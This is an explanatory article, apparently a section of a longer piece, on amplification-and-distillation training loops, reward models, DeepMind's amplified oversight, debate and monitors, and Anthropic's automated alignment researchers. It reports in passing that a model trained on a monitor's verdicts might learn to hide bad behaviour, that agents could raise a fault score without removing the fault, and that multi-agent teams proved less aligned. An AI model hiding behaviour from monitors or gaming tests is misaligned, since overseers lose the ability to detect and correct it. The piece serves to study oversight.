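After five generations, the model solved about three times as many of the block and box puzzles as at the start, and five times as many of the rover puzzles. The original model's block plans mostly had 20 steps or fewer, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35. As in the 2018 experiments, solutions to easy problems helped the model learn harder ones. But progress slowed after the third generation. The researchers tested each generation on the same puzzles that supplied its training data, so the figures don't show how well the model would do on new puzzles.

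The researchers never specified a numerical reward, but Corrêa and colleagues prove that the loop is a form of reinforcement learning. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods of this kind, the change to the model's adjustable numbers is proportional to

Σ R(y) ∇ log P(y | x)

where y is an attempt at puzzle x, R(y) is its reward, and ∇ log P(y | x) is the direction of change that makes the attempt more likely. If successes earn 1 and failures earn 0, the failures drop out of the sum. What remains is the same direction of change as in imitating the successful attempts. Attempts by earlier generations need extra weights, because the current model would produce them more or less often than its predecessors did.

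The same process can happen without anyone planning it. People tend to publish a chatbot's output when it is useful to them, and developers collect text from the web to train later models. Corrêa and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 learned from web pages that already contained text from GPT-3. Users' choices about what to publish act as a reward that nobody has written down. If city officials published only the reports that favoured their own tram line, a later model could learn to write such reports. The researchers warn that this reward might work against safety training, and that the effects of biased selection could build up over generations of models.

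### Where the objective comes from

The two kinds of loop have similar steps but get their objectives from different places:

| Part of the loop | The 2018 scheme | Training on checked attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra effort | A person puts subquestions to copies of the model | The model reasons for longer or tries many times |
| Final answer | The person combines the subanswers | A program accepts or rejects whole attempts |
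| What the next model learns | The answer, without the steps | Usually the accepted reasoning as well as the answer |
| Objective | The person's judgement | The program's test |
| Questions the model never gets right | The person may still find a way to split them | There is nothing to train on |

In the second loop, a checker program provides a signal from outside the model, as the result of each game did for AlphaZero. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its MAI-Thinking-1 model kept improving through prolonged reinforcement learning of this general kind, without learning from other companies' models, and scored 97.0 percent on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

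Where no program can test an answer, developers can use a reward model. This lets the loop run on essays or advice, but the raters' mistakes carry over into training. ACCESS Newswire's *Rednote Releases First Open-Weight Model in the dots3 Series* (2026), a company press release, says that models have advanced rapidly in fields such as mathematics and coding because answers are fairly easy to check. It contrasts these fields with planning a trip or renovating a home, where users may not know everything they want at the start. Rednote therefore trains its model to evaluate its own progress as it works. The model gets feedback sooner, but the evaluations also need a standard, and a model could learn to rate a bad plan highly.

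A person judges more slowly than a program does, but could in principle judge a transit design that neither a program nor an ordinary rater can.

Readers can't tell from the names of the steps which kind of objective a developer used. *SAGE-32B* (2026) describes a "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline in which a model learns from 5 million examples of a larger DeepSeek model using software tools. In a later stage, the model also learns to correct failed attempts with the help of a critique. Its better answers come mainly from the larger teacher, whereas in the 2018 scheme they come from a person using copies of the same model. This pipeline can help a smaller model catch up with its teacher, but it doesn't improve the teacher.

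### Deep Cogito's open models

Deep Cogito, a San Francisco company, makes the most direct claim to use the scheme. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) announced five models that the company says it trained by "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", which it calls an alignment strategy. The model uses more computation to reach a better solution (amplification), then learns to produce such solutions with less computation (distillation).

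A footnote compares the amplification step to reasoning in writing, verifying answers and sampling several responses. The announcement doesn't mention a person who splits questions or coordinates copies. Deep Cogito says the method isn't limited to mathematics and programming, but it doesn't explain what identifies the better answer when no program can, so the objective could come from a learned reward, the model's own judgement or something else.

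Deep Cogito also claims that the method is not limited by the overseer's intelligence. It compares the method to the Go program AlphaGo, but describes no equivalent of a game's result for open-ended questions. Its *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) acknowledges that developers still need reliable ways to supervise systems much smarter than people.

In that second release, Deep Cogito used distillation to train three of its four models mainly to answer well without reasoning first. The models learned from answers they had reached with reasoning. For the largest model, the company also gave a training signal for the reasoning itself, whereas many developers reward only the final answer. Deep Cogito says this model's reasoning was 60 percent shorter than that of DeepSeek R1, a comparable model.

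Deep Cogito's *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (2025) describes the company's method as "process supervision" of reasoning and no longer mentions amplification. Together AI, which sells access to the model, still credits iterated distillation and amplification, while Design for Online's *Deep Cogito* describes self-play with reinforcement learning.

Outsiders can confirm some of the company's claims about v2.1 and its predecessors but not the central one:

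| Claim | Evidence from outside the company |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the models | Confirmed |
| v2.1 scores well on standard tests | Scores on two websites agree closely |
| The models reason more briefly than similar ones | Anyone with the models could measure this |
| All eight models cost under $3.5 million | None |
| The company trained them by iterated amplification | None |

The European Open Source AI Index's *Cogito* (2026) found the v2.1 model and its licence but no training code, no data from the company's own training and no peer-reviewed paper. Together AI reports that v2.1 scored 77.7 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions. Design for Online, which collects scores from an independent testing firm and a model-sharing site, reports 76.8 percent, so the model seems about as capable as the company says.

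Good scores for Deep Cogito's v2.1 don't show that amplification produced them, because the company started from a DeepSeek base model that already contained much of the necessary knowledge. To measure what amplification added, the company would have to train the same base model with and without it, using the same data and amount of computation. The three announcements also report no tests of whether the repeated training preserved alignment, even though preserving alignment was the main reason for proposing iterated amplification.

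### Google DeepMind's amplified oversight

In Google DeepMind's safety plan, the objective still comes from people, and models help them judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls this amplified oversight. The goal is for a person's feedback to be as good as it would be if they understood all of a model's reasons for an output and could reflect on it without limit. This applies Christiano's idea of informed oversight to one output at a time.

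The plan is to add more help with evaluation as tasks get harder. If a program can check the output, developers use the program. If people can judge it, developers train on their ratings. When the output becomes too difficult to judge, another model can point out mistakes, and when people can't tell whether those criticisms are right, a further model can challenge them. This leads to debate, which DeepMind intends to focus on. Researchers can use the theory of debate to find weaknesses before superhuman models exist, and current language models are good enough for some experiments.

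Shah and colleagues discuss iterated amplification only briefly. They note that the burden of combining the answers to subquestions is initially on the person. They generally prefer methods that fit easily into current training, because they think powerful AI could arrive by 2030 and want safeguards that developers can apply quickly.

They would also use amplified oversight to watch models after training. A monitor that needs few resources would check every output and pass the most suspicious ones to a process that needs more, such as a debate. They caution against training a model on a monitor's verdicts, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

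Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a related idea at DeepMind by checking the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. A model split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of attempts that agreed with the majority. People then judged the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62 percent or less.

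| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| The model | 87.7% |
| The model, with people judging the uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence the model had found | 91.3% |

The combination worked because people and the model had trouble with different sentences. On the sentences where the model was uncertain, people without help were right 71.3 percent of the time and the model only 60.5 percent. But the figures imply that the model was wrong about roughly 125 of the other 1,638 sentences, which it judged confidently and nobody checked.

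When people saw the model's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. They did better with just search results and quotations. As they gained practice, even the search results and quotations stopped helping, and help that steered them more towards an answer made their judgements worse. Developers of iterated amplification may face the same problem, since a way of consulting the model that helps in one round could do harm in a later one.

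These results support the premise that assistance improves answers. But the researchers measured the combined system's accuracy and did not train another model on its judgements. They also scored the system against the judgements of carefully chosen people, so the questions were not beyond human ability.

### Models that criticise and supervise other models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both used models to supervise other models since before 2025. Shah and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment at OpenAI in which Nat McAleese and others trained a critic model to find faults in code. People using the critic caught more faults than people working without it. Jain and colleagues add that people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone, so the person's contribution to the final judgement is less clear than the critic's.

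Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, comes closer to a full loop of amplification and distillation. A model criticises and revises its answers using a written list of principles, then learns from the revisions. Models' judgements also supply rewards for training. Criticism and revision replace the person working with assistants, and training on the revisions is a form of distillation. The objective comes from principles people wrote in advance, and no person has to work through each question. If the principles omit something people care about, such as quiet streets, the process will not reliably add it.

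More recently, Anthropic has used models as researchers to look for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), the models proposed ideas, ran experiments and did better than human researchers. The paper presents this as a way to expand work on scalable oversight, and discusses whether models could eventually help to align themselves.

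*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gave agents a more practical task in August. Each agent, built with Claude Opus 4.8, developed training methods to reduce one of ten faults, such as deception, flattery or giving in to users who try to get around the safety rules. The study measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed.

Anthropic reports that the method closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score for deception, equivalent to raising a score from 60 to 94 out of 100. Across the ten faults, the share ranged from 26 to 96 percent. The methods largely preserved the models' general abilities and also worked on models more than four times as large.

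Anthropic compared the agents with 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to devise methods. It says that human researchers closed 20 percent of the gap on deception and that Claude's best method performed 20 percent better than the best human proposal. The two figures presumably compare different things. Only the agents could test and revise their methods, so Anthropic treats the result mainly as evidence that people could refine methods that Claude finds.

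In an early study in the same paper, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the training for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored close to the released model on the ten faults. According to the paper, these scores don't measure overall alignment.

This work automates the search for training methods, but the agents still aim to improve scores on tests for faults that people already know how to recognise. An agent that tries many methods could find one that raises the score without removing the fault. Anthropic checked the best method with a separate audit that used longer conversations, which makes it less likely that this happened. Nobody has a similar test for whether a transit system suits a city, so agents working on that question would have no score to improve.

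Shah and colleagues describe OpenAI as focusing on automating alignment research, whereas they themselves see automation as a way to speed up research rather than as its main aim.

### What the extra effort costs

Christiano thought that an alignment method had almost no hope if it made AI development even ten times slower, because less careful developers would get ahead. The 2018 experiments needed only about twice the usual computation, but they used artificial tasks.

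Extra computation doesn't make a method uncompetitive if it makes the model more capable. Developers already pay for long reasoning and repeated attempts for that reason. But the returns diminish. Microsoft AI describes its model's improvement as log-linear, so each equal gain requires multiplying the computation by the same factor. If ten times the computation adds 5 points to a score, adding another 5 takes a hundred times the original amount.

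Oversight is harder to justify commercially when it makes a model safer but no more capable. DeepMind's plan limits the cost by using expensive methods selectively. If debating an answer costs 100 times as much as producing it, debating every answer would raise the total cost to 101 times the cost of producing the answers alone. If a monitor that adds 1 percent to the cost sends one answer in 1,000 to a debate, the total rises by 11 percent. How well this works depends on whether the monitor picks out the answers that need a debate.

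Selective use also saves people's time. In Jain and colleagues' study, people made about 25 judgements an hour and an average of 5.5 judgements per sentence. At that rate, judging all 1,918 sentences takes about 420 hours, and judging only the 280 uncertain ones takes about 60.

Human-led amplification might be affordable if alignment needs few examples. If one person spent an hour with several copies of a model on each of 2,400 examples, the work would take a little over a year, which is a small expense for a large developer. But Anthropic's 2,400 examples corrected known faults in an already capable model. Teaching a model to answer questions beyond any person's ability could take far more examples, and each could take much longer than an hour.

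### People coordinating copies

No published system appears to have learned from people coordinating copies of a model on questions that people couldn't check. In their April 2025 plan, Shah and colleagues cited several experiments on critics and debate, but only the 2018 paper on iterated amplification, in which a program took the person's place. DeepMind's fact-checking study and Anthropic's automated researchers are not examples of this either, and Deep Cogito has not disclosed one.

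OpenAI's 2021 work on summarizing books came closest to amplification, because people trained the model without reading the whole books. But a program split the text, and anyone with enough time could check the summaries.

Developers now use groups of models that work together, often with a model coordinating them. This makes the third premise, that a combination of aligned assistants is itself aligned, a practical question. Anthropic studied teams of AI agents with a common goal and found that their solutions were more effective than those of single agents but less aligned. This doesn't disprove the premise, because the single agents were presumably not perfectly aligned either.
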